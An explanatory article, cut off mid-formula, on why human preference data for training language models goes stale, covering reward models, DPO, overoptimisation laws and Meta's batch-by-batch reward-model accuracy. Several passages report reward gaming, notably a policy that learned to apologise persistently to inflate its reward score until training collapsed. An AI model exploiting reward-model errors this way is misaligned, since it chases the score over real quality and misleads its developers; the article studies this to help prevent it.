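# Staleness in human preference data as language models improve, and whether synthetic preference data can keep pace

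## What is preference data, and what does it mean for it to go stale?

Preference data consist of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two or more responses to it, and a record of which response somebody judged better. Developers use them in the later stages of training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By then the model can already write fluent text, and the comparisons help steer it towards answers that people find helpful, honest and safe. Developers ask people which of two attempts they prefer because a computer cannot check a poem or a piece of advice the way it can check the answer to a sum.

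Language models wrote those attempts, and language models change quickly. A 2022 comparison covers two responses from that year, and a model in training in 2026 would probably write neither. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), who set out in *Self-Taught Evaluators* to train a judge of responses without human labels, wrote that such data "becomes stale as models improve". Staleness here means a loss of training value. An old verdict may still be right about its two responses but be of little use for training a model that writes quite different ones.

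### One preference pair

Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows the poems that two leading models wrote in February 2025 for the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One uses neat couplets to describe a fish that finds wonders in a small round bowl. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the old joke about a goldfish's three-second memory. If an annotator reads both and picks one, the prompt, the two poems and the pick make up one preference pair.

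Procedures for collecting preference data differ. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had three to five people judge every pair. Annotators used a six-step scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or marked neither response as valid, and the team averaged the three verdicts that agreed most. Single verdicts are noisy, and Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

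### From a choice to a training signal

To train on such choices, developers turn them into numbers with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If poem A scores 1.5 and poem B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the gap matters, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores.

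Nobody can observe r, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where A is always the response that the annotator preferred:

reward model loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other poem, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31 and a larger correction to the reward model.

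The reward model then guides reinforcement learning. The model now in training, which the field calls the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, y is a response it has just written, and π₀ is the reference, a frozen copy of the model from which training began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the price of moving. Every y is new text that no annotator has seen. One purpose of the penalty, on the account of Rafailov and colleagues, is to stop the policy from wandering out of the range where the reward model is accurate.

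Their own method, DPO, does away with the separate reward model. The goal above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for r gives β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

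DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, the policy reaches the 73% of the goldfish example when its two log ratios are, for example, +6 and −4, since they differ by 10 and 0.1 × 10 = 1. For a poem of sixty tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write), +6 means each token is about a tenth more likely than under the reference.

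Reinforcement learning scores responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO, in its basic form, only adjusts the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, whoever wrote them. The derivation assumes pairs sampled from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that people would rather reuse public datasets. For that case, they advised first training the reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between it and the unknown model that generated the data.

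Preference pairs are on-policy when their responses come from the current policy or a very recent version of it, and off-policy when they come from other or older models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compares the two kinds using the same prompts. Its off-policy set keeps the prompts and responses of a public dataset, while its on-policy set replaces the responses with two new samples per prompt from the policy. A single ranking model labels both sets, so a difference in results cannot come from a change of annotator. Whether a pair is on-policy depends on the model being trained, so pairs that were on-policy when sampled are slightly off-policy after a day of training.

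### The warning of 2019

Researchers have worried about this since the method was introduced. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on human choices among four candidate texts. They warned that once the policy differs much from its starting point, the reward model faces "a large distributional shift", because it learned from one model's samples and has to score another's. They therefore kept collecting labels on samples from the current policy during training, and retrained the reward model 19 times.

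Collecting labels throughout training helped on some tasks but not others. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels on the starting model's samples did as well as 5,000 gathered during training. For summarising Reddit posts, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the policy trained with continuing collection 64% of the time according to the paper's table of human evaluations (the introduction gives 71%). For news articles, they preferred it 65% of the time. But label quality was harder to check when labels fed straight into a running system, and the team failed to notice that labellers were rewarding summaries that copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues ended up recommending that labels be collected in batches, with the policy trained on each batch before it generates the samples for the next.

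All of this happened within the life of one model. The concern now is that the same gap can span years and different developers, because a public dataset remains in use after the models that generated its responses have been replaced.

### Who wrote the responses

Three widely used datasets show how closely preference data are tied to the time they were made. Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons in HH-RLHF, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* without human annotators. The NVIDIA team put together HelpSteer3-Preference.

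| Dataset | Released | Models that wrote the responses | Size | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | Anthropic's own models, mostly of 52 billion parameters: a lightly adapted language model, the same model with a filter that kept its best samples, and versions trained on earlier feedback | about 162,000 comparisons | crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 17 models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bard, and versions of LLaMA2-Chat, UltraLM, WizardLM, Vicuna, Alpaca, MPT, Falcon, StarChat and Pythia | 63,967 prompts with four responses each | GPT-4 |
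| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 17 models popular in August 2024, from the Nemotron 4, Gemma, Mistral, Phi 3, Granite and Snowflake Arctic families | 40,476 comparisons | more than 6,400 human annotators |

In 2025 Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA described the models that generated the responses in HH-RLHF as "relatively weak models (by May 2025 standards)". By the end of 2026, the same description fits the models that generated the responses in their own dataset, HelpSteer3. The parts of HelpSteer3 also date from different times. Its coding and multilingual prompts come from conversations that users shared before April 2023, its other prompts come from a collection that closed in April 2024, and its generators were chosen seven months before its release.

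Replacing human annotators with a model does not stop the responses in a preference dataset from becoming outdated. GPT-4 supplied every score in UltraFeedback, but the dataset still compares responses from models such as Alpaca and Pythia. It was nonetheless hugely influential, and Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, credits it with setting off the wave of DPO training. He also reports an unresolved split over who should do the labelling, with synthetic preference data performing about as well as human data in academic work while the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

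*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) defines when the responses in a preference pair are too old, using an example from machine translation at Amazon. The company's archive holds human corrections of an old system's translations, and in each pair, the corrected version is preferred to the raw one. The newer model often translates better than both. *StalePO* calls the data stale for that model if, in a non-negligible share of cases, the preferred response is better than the model's own on a few dimensions of quality, such as house style, and worse on all the others.

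This hurts DPO training because the loss falls whenever the gap between A and B widens, even if the policy would have written something better than either. When Dhaipule and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model with DPO on 24,000 English-to-Hindi pairs of this kind, the share of segments passing all seven quality checks changed by −0.4 percentage points, well within the noise. Training on the pairs with a modified loss raised the share by 14.9 points. This loss tends to lower the probability of both recorded responses while holding the policy to its own output. The team had filtered those pairs for improvements in style and punctuation; on unfiltered English-to-Turkish pairs, the gain was 4.6 points. Translation with human corrections is also a special case, because in most chat data a model wrote both responses and nobody corrected either.

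### Prompts, labels and reward models age too

Old responses are the main concern here, because each new generation of models makes them more outdated, even if nothing else changes. The other parts of preference data go stale for different reasons.

Prompts go stale when people start asking for different things. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) split about a year of real ChatGPT-style conversations from the WildChat collection into twelve "months". They trained one copy of a small model on conversations up to month 3 and another on conversations up to month 7. When the two were compared on month-7 prompts, the month-3 model lost 53% of the time and won about 30%. The newer conversations also contain newer answers, so the newer prompts may not explain the whole difference. Prompts also don't always get harder.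 *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the complexity of users' messages rose about one and a half times in Bing Copilot over the study period, while the average length of users' sentences in WildChat fell slightly.

Preference labels can go stale when the developer changes the standard for judging responses. Anthropic at first told crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the comparison tests in *Constitutional AI* (2022), it asked workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two equally harmless responses. The preference model, Anthropic's name for its reward model, was still trained on the older labels, so it probably kept rewarding evasiveness that the new tests penalised.

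People's preferences also change without any instruction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models and can also vote that both are bad. They kept only contests between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when voters cast over nine-tenths of those votes.

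This is fairly good news for preference pairs, which record only which response won, but less good for the absolute judgements used alongside them. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, for example, discarded every pair for which even one annotator had found neither response valid, and this rule would presumably discard more pairs if people became pickier. Some apparent drift is also just inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people the same choice between two hypothetical kidney patients several times within about two weeks, and on average 6–20% of the answers changed, depending on the case.

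A reward model, or a language model trained to act as a judge, can go out of date even if its weights don't change, because the preference pairs it was trained on go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a project that improved chat models in production over successive rounds. Its reward models picked the preferred response in later, unseen batches about 55–60% of the time for one kind of chat data and 50–55% for another, where random guessing would get 50%.

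## Why do comparisons between weaker responses say little about stronger ones?

Weaker models make large, obvious mistakes, and many labels comparing their responses record only which response made the worse mistake. Stronger models rarely make those mistakes, so their responses differ in smaller ways, and the old labels hold little information about which of those differences people care about. This gap in coverage is the main reason preference pairs lose value. Pairs also lose value during training, because DPO stops learning from a pair once the policy clearly separates its two responses, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Even so, pairs of responses from weaker models sometimes improve a much stronger one.

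### Labels on gross faults leave the finer points open

Suppose a patient describes alarming symptoms and asks what is wrong. One early chatbot might have given only general health advice while another named the likely illness, and any annotator would have picked the second. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two much stronger responses to a medical prompt of this kind. The paper's scoring system rated them equal until it gained a new criterion, whether the response said that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Annotators comparing the two early chatbots would not have recorded anything about imaging.

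A reward model can learn only what the labels depend on. If the chosen responses in a dataset are on topic and the rejected ones aren't, a scoring rule that rewards advice about imaging fits the labels as well as one that ignores or penalises it. These rules differ only in how they score strong responses. The old data doesn't show which rule is right, so which one the reward model learns depends on chance and on the underlying language model's existing biases.

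Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how tightly data pin down an unknown number. The standard error of a good estimate is about one over the square root of the total information, so four times as much information halves the error. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this to Bradley-Terry comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information that one pair carries about the weight on a feature is

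information = p(1 − p) · (difference in that feature)²

where p is the probability that A beats B. The term p(1 − p) is also the slope of the sigmoid at the pair's reward gap. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 in an even contest and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

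Now suppose the true reward is 2·f1 + 2·f2, where f1 measures whether a response is coherent and on topic, and f2 measures how well it handles the finer points. In the old pairs, one response is ahead by 2 on f1. That response is ahead by 0.2 on f2 in half the pairs and behind by 0.2 in the other half. In the new pairs, both responses are equally coherent, and one is ahead by 0.5 on f2.

| Pair | Gap in reward | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight on f2 |
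|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, coherent response ahead on f2 | 4.4 | 98.8% | 0.012 | 0.0005 |
| Old, coherent response behind on f2 | 3.6 | 97.3% | 0.026 | 0.0010 |
| New | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.049 |

The old pairs average about 0.0008, so one new pair carries roughly 65 times as much information about the weight on f2. The difference in f2 is 2.5 times as large in the new pair, and information grows with the square of that difference, which accounts for a factor of 6.25. The remaining factor of about 10 comes from the new pair's responses being more evenly matched. Estimating the weight to within a standard error of 0.2, a tenth of its true value, would take about 510 new pairs or 33,000 old ones.

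These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the weight on f1 is already known. If the old pairs also had to determine that weight, the ratio would rise to about 75. On the other hand, the example's only noise comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Real annotators tend to be less reliable on close pairs, which would shrink the new pairs' advantage.

The formula seems useful in practice. Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to send to annotators, using two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Rules based on Fisher information gave some of the best and most stable results. Rules that select only close contests, or only pairs with very different features, each use one half of the formula.

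### DPO stops learning from pairs it has already separated

In DPO, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, creates a related problem. Write m for the margin inside the DPO loss, which is β times the gap between the log ratios of A and B. The loss is then −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which is the same as −σ(−m). Because the reference is frozen, m changes only through the policy's own probabilities for A and B. The chain rule then gives the gradient in the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues:

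gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(A | x) − ∇ log π(B | x) ]

Each gradient descent step pushes the probability of A up and that of B down, with a strength proportional to σ(−m). At the start of training, m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5. In the goldfish example, where m had reached 1, it is 0.27. At m = 4 it is 0.018, and at m = 6 it is about 0.002.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without the weight. But the weight also leaves a pair with little to contribute once the policy has separated its two responses, and the policy probably separates obvious contrasts first. The weight depends on the policy's current margin, not on how much better A really is. Every pair therefore starts at 0.5, however old it is, and a stale dataset can still cause large changes early in training. Later, the largest weights belong to pairs that the policy still ranks in the opposite order to their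 labels, and some of those labels are wrong.

Those changes also apply to the wrong text. If the policy would almost never write A or B, making A more likely and B less likely has almost no direct effect on what it writes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state an extreme version of this as a theorem: if a good response never appears in the data, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. They also derive the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by

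( frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses )^(1/β)

For a response that none of the old models would have written, both frequencies are practically zero, so the data give no usable estimate of the ratio.

The theorem applies to a model that can adjust each response's probability separately. In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so training on old text also shifts the probability of new text, though not always in the right direction. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the reward implied by a DPO-style model depends heavily on the exact tokens in a response. Raising the reward for one response can leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for a paraphrase.

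The team trained DPO-style and ordinary reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models. The ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, handled paraphrased and translated responses better. The DPO-style models did as well or better on maths and code. This suggests that DPO is the riskier way to use old preference pairs when a newer model mainly phrases things differently, and that the choice of method matters less when the subject has changed.

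### Training moves the policy away from the evidence

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in use, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, which inflated its scores, and the training run collapsed. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall.

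*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because the experiment would have required a huge number of human labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking the policy's score from the gold model.

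They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one that the small reward model likes best. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gain R in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

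The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to the data. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The first, a, describes how much true quality improves per unit of distance before errors take over. Ordinary noise in the reward model makes it smaller. The second, b, describes how quickly the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

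True quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for instance, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from more than that lowers true quality. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning breaks down very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

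Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, so the stronger policy didn't exploit the reward model's errors any faster in this experiment.

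Noise alone can't explain why quality eventually falls. If the reward model's score were true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, harder optimisation would bring smaller and smaller gains but no losses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a result of this kind for errors that are independent of quality and very rarely extreme. It also finds that real reward models rarely produce extreme scores, and concludes from this that the errors in the experiments of Gao and colleagues must depend on quality, with the most overrated responses tending to be bad ones. Poor coverage could produce such errors, because a reward model whose weights on the finer points are nearly arbitrary will keep making the same mistakes.

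Pairs from weaker models mostly miss the top range of response quality, where Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model's errors do the most damage. They ranked the starting policy's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Because the optimal policy weights responses by e^(reward/β), an error at rank u counts in proportion to e^(u/β). With β at 0.1, a mistake at the 95th percentile matters 90 times as much as the same mistake at the median. In their simulations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly soon came close to the best possible result. One that reversed the order of the top responses looked fine at first but failed badly as the policy moved further from its starting point.

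They also tested rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and then refined them by comparing two sample responses. On pairs of strong responses, rubrics refined with two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the judge 45.8% of the time, compared with 42.2% for rubrics refined with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. (Ties counted as errors, so the figures can fall below 50%.) Comparing four pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro responses raised agreement to 49.2%. On pairs of weak responses, rubrics refined with the weaker model's responses did slightly better (67.9% against 66.7%), but with 1,000 prompts that difference could easily be chance. A rubric is not a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the experiment does vary the strength of the compared responses, and the stronger ones produced rubrics that were more accurate on strong pairs.

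### Later versions of the overoptimisation laws

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and two similar methods also overoptimise, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too when GPT-4's judgments of summaries replace the gold score. When they let the policy move far from the reference model, it often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse.

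Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one:

best achievable gain ∝ √( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. They tested the part about M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, and the square root of M only 80.3%. (Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%.) The rule implies that developers should let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows, because anything beyond that risks overoptimisation.

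It also suggests that a partly stale dataset may be worth much more than its share of relevant pairs would imply, although Aouad and colleagues didn't test this because they sampled all their responses from one fixed model. In their theory, a comparison carries information only about the responses in it, and every other response counts as average. If just a tenth of 300,000 old pairs were relevant to what a new policy writes, √(log M) would fall from 3.55 to 3.21, or only about 10%. If none were relevant, the achievable gain would be zero.

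Gao and colleagues also used their law to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term:

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

Each doubling of the number of stages then adds about 0.69·b·d. This assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances can be added together, neither of which the team tested.

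All of these laws describe a policy that starts from the distribution that produced the reward model's data and then moves away from it. A new model trained on an old public dataset starts from a different distribution. The same effects should apply to it, but we can't use these curves to estimate its losses.

### When weak pairs still help

In the Fisher information example, coherence and the finer points were separate features with separate weights. If the reward model instead treats both as degrees of a single quality, such as accuracy, with a single weight, the old pair can be more informative despite its lopsided outcome. An old pair that differs by 2 in this quality has a reward gap of 4 and carries 0.071 units of information about the weight, while a new pair that differs by 0.5 carries 0.049. The coverage argument therefore depends on whether strong responses differ in new ways or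 only by smaller amounts in the same quality.

Sometimes the same standard clearly applies to weaker and stronger responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter model was only about as good as the model being trained, but the trained model's average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found a similar effect on reasoning problems, where pairs from two weak models helped about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

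Geng and colleagues suggest that a preference pair shows a direction of improvement, and that a strong model can continue in that direction past both examples. In one test, they trained a model that used about six bold section headings per response to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Afterwards it averaged 81 headings per response and turned nearly every word into a heading. The preference carried over to responses far beyond anything in the data, which contained no evidence about when to stop adding headings.

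Their results also show limits to this effect. Training on pairs from models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, both much weaker than the model being trained, raised its average score by only 2.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences, gained just 0.6 points on eight benchmarks from the weaker responses in UltraFeedback. The large gains came from a model that had not yet had any preference training, so it probably still had many coarse faults to correct.

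A theorem in the same paper points the same way. It covers a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's answers over those of a weaker teacher. If c is the similarity between the student and a perfect classifier, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, the useful part of the signal is

(gap between the two teachers) · (1 − c²)

At c = 0.5 the second factor is 0.75, and at c = 0.99 it is 0.02. The misleading part of the signal can also shrink as the student improves, but its upper limit falls more slowly. The same pair of weak teachers therefore becomes less reliable as the student approaches perfection.

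Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helps DPO even when the gap between chosen and rejected responses stays the same. This is compatible up to a point with the results of Geng and colleagues, who also saw gains from improving the chosen responses, but only until these were about as good as the policy's own. Most of their benchmarks test knowledge, maths and code, where right answers exist and the same standard of correctness applies to weak and strong models. The results may not carry over as well to advice, style and judgement.

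It is also unclear how general reward models' standards are. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, review the evidence for reasoning tasks and conclude that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, still become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes. More data may help. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 responses from other models to 5,000 of the policy's own didn't make a Bradley-Terry reward model better at guiding the policy, but they note that other teams have trained successful reward models on other models' responses, using as many as 20 million samples.

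## How much accuracy do reward models lose on responses from newer models?

In the best-documented case, a reward model lost about two-thirds of its accuracy advantage over random guessing in less than a month. Reward models trained on one public dataset and tested on another usually lose less, even when the datasets are years apart. These figures don't measure the effect of newer responses alone, because the prompts and labelling also changed. The few experiments that isolate that effect used small models or artificial changes.

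### Meta's batch-by-batch table

The best-documented case is *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes fifteen versions of Meta's model for playing AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta released a version, gathered conversations, asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging, trained reward models on their choices, and used the reward models to train the next version. For "static" pairs, annotators read an existing conversation and compared candidates for the final reply. For "interactive" pairs, they chatted with a character and compared two replies at every turn.

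Meta trained four reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on data from late 2024. It trained each one on every preference pair collected up to a certain date, then tested all four on every batch. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with static pairs before the slash and interactive pairs after it.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
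| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The diagonal shows each reward model's accuracy on the newest batch in its training data, and cells to the right show its accuracy on batches collected later. The September model scored 72.5% on static pairs from its own batch and between 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three. On interactive pairs, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about chance.

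Some batches may be harder than others, so it is safer to compare models within a column, where each is tested on the same pairs. On October's static pairs, the September model was 14.9 points behind the model that had trained on October's data. The previous model was 16.8 points behind in November and 12.3 points behind in December.

Label noise makes these gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose a fraction e of the test labels is wrong at random, and a reward model picks the truly better reply with probability a. Then

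measured accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) · (a − 0.5)

Noise shrinks every model's lead over guessing by the same factor, so the factor cancels when we divide one lead by another on the same batch:

share of signal retained = (accuracy of the older model − 0.5) / (accuracy of the retrained model − 0.5)

For static pairs, the share was 33% in October (7.2 / 22.1), 25% in November and 49% in December. For interactive pairs, it was 2%, 8% and 27% in the same months. These shares are correct only if Meta held the test pairs out of training, since any overlap would inflate the retrained model's score.

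Retraining restored accuracy on each new batch with almost no loss on the old ones. The December model did slightly better on September's static pairs than the September model had (74.2% against 72.5%). But retraining did little to improve accuracy on later batches. The October model was trained on more and newer data than the September model, yet the two were level on November's static pairs, and the October model was 2 points worse on December's. Only the November model did noticeably better on a batch it had not seen.

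### Better replies are only one possible cause

Nearly all of the drop came with the first new batch, and the September model's static scores were almost the same in December as in October. The coverage gap between weaker and stronger replies doesn't explain this timing very well. If steadily improving replies were the main cause, the model should have done worse in December.

After that loss, the September model performed about as well as a model with no relevant training. In a separate experiment on pairs from user traffic, Meta's baseline, which had not trained on those pairs, agreed with a single annotator's label 59% of the time. The comparison is loose because the test pairs were different, but it suggests that most of what the reward model learned from one batch was specific to that batch. *CharacterFlywheel* similarly concludes that each batch captured "relatively distinct preference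 patterns".

Several things could have made the batches distinct. The models that produced the replies changed, and some replies were rewritten alternatives generated with prompts written by experts. The characters and users also varied. Meta introduced image generation in versions 9 and 10 and revised some of the questions that annotators answered. But it kept the core annotation guidelines as constant as it could, and the stable scores on old batches suggest that new labels didn't contradict old ones.

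In a chat product, a new model changes the prompts as well, because they include the model's earlier replies in the conversation. Meta isolated this effect in a live test of two copies of the same model, one trained with reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much users engage, among those who engage at all) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly users engage).

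To isolate the effect of the responses, a developer could sample new ones from December's model on September's prompts and have the same annotators compare them under September's guidelines. Responses from a better model may also be closer in quality, which would lower any reward model's accuracy. The developer would therefore need to compare the September reward model with one trained on a separate set of the new pairs. Sampling from September's model on December's prompts would isolate the effect of the prompts. Relabelling a sample of September's pairs in December would show whether the annotators' standards had changed.

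### Experiments that change only the responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on UltraFeedback, then generated new responses to its validation prompts with Llama 3 8B Instruct and with a Llama 3 8B model trained with several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's protocol, so only the responses changed.

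The team was more interested in comparing two kinds of reward model than in measuring the loss. On the new responses, ordinary reward models were more accurate than the rewards implied by DPO-trained models. Across the team's five settings, most of which also changed the prompts and the annotators, the DPO rewards trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

An older experiment measured the loss, but under an artificial change. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained to judge English summaries and machine-translated its test data into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% on the original English to 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, and to 65.7% when only the responses were. The labels stayed the same, so this is good evidence that reward models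 are more sensitive to changes in responses than in prompts. But translation does not make a summary better, so the result may not carry over to responses from stronger models.

LeVine and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The average mismatch rose from 14.5% to 20.0% when the responses were translated. They then replaced, inserted or deleted random words. With a few changes, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, and confidence caught up only when the text was badly garbled. Responses from a newer model are fluent and look familiar, so they are probably closer to the lightly altered text. A developer can't count on an outdated reward model to have low confidence when it is wrong.

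*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect reward models to lose accuracy on newer models' responses even when labelling standards stay the same. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data. The best approximation for another model's responses is generally different, and even unlimited labels on the old responses would not close the gap.

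Their remedy needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving each one the weight

w = π_now(A | x) · π_now(B | x) / ( π_old(A | x) · π_old(B | x) )

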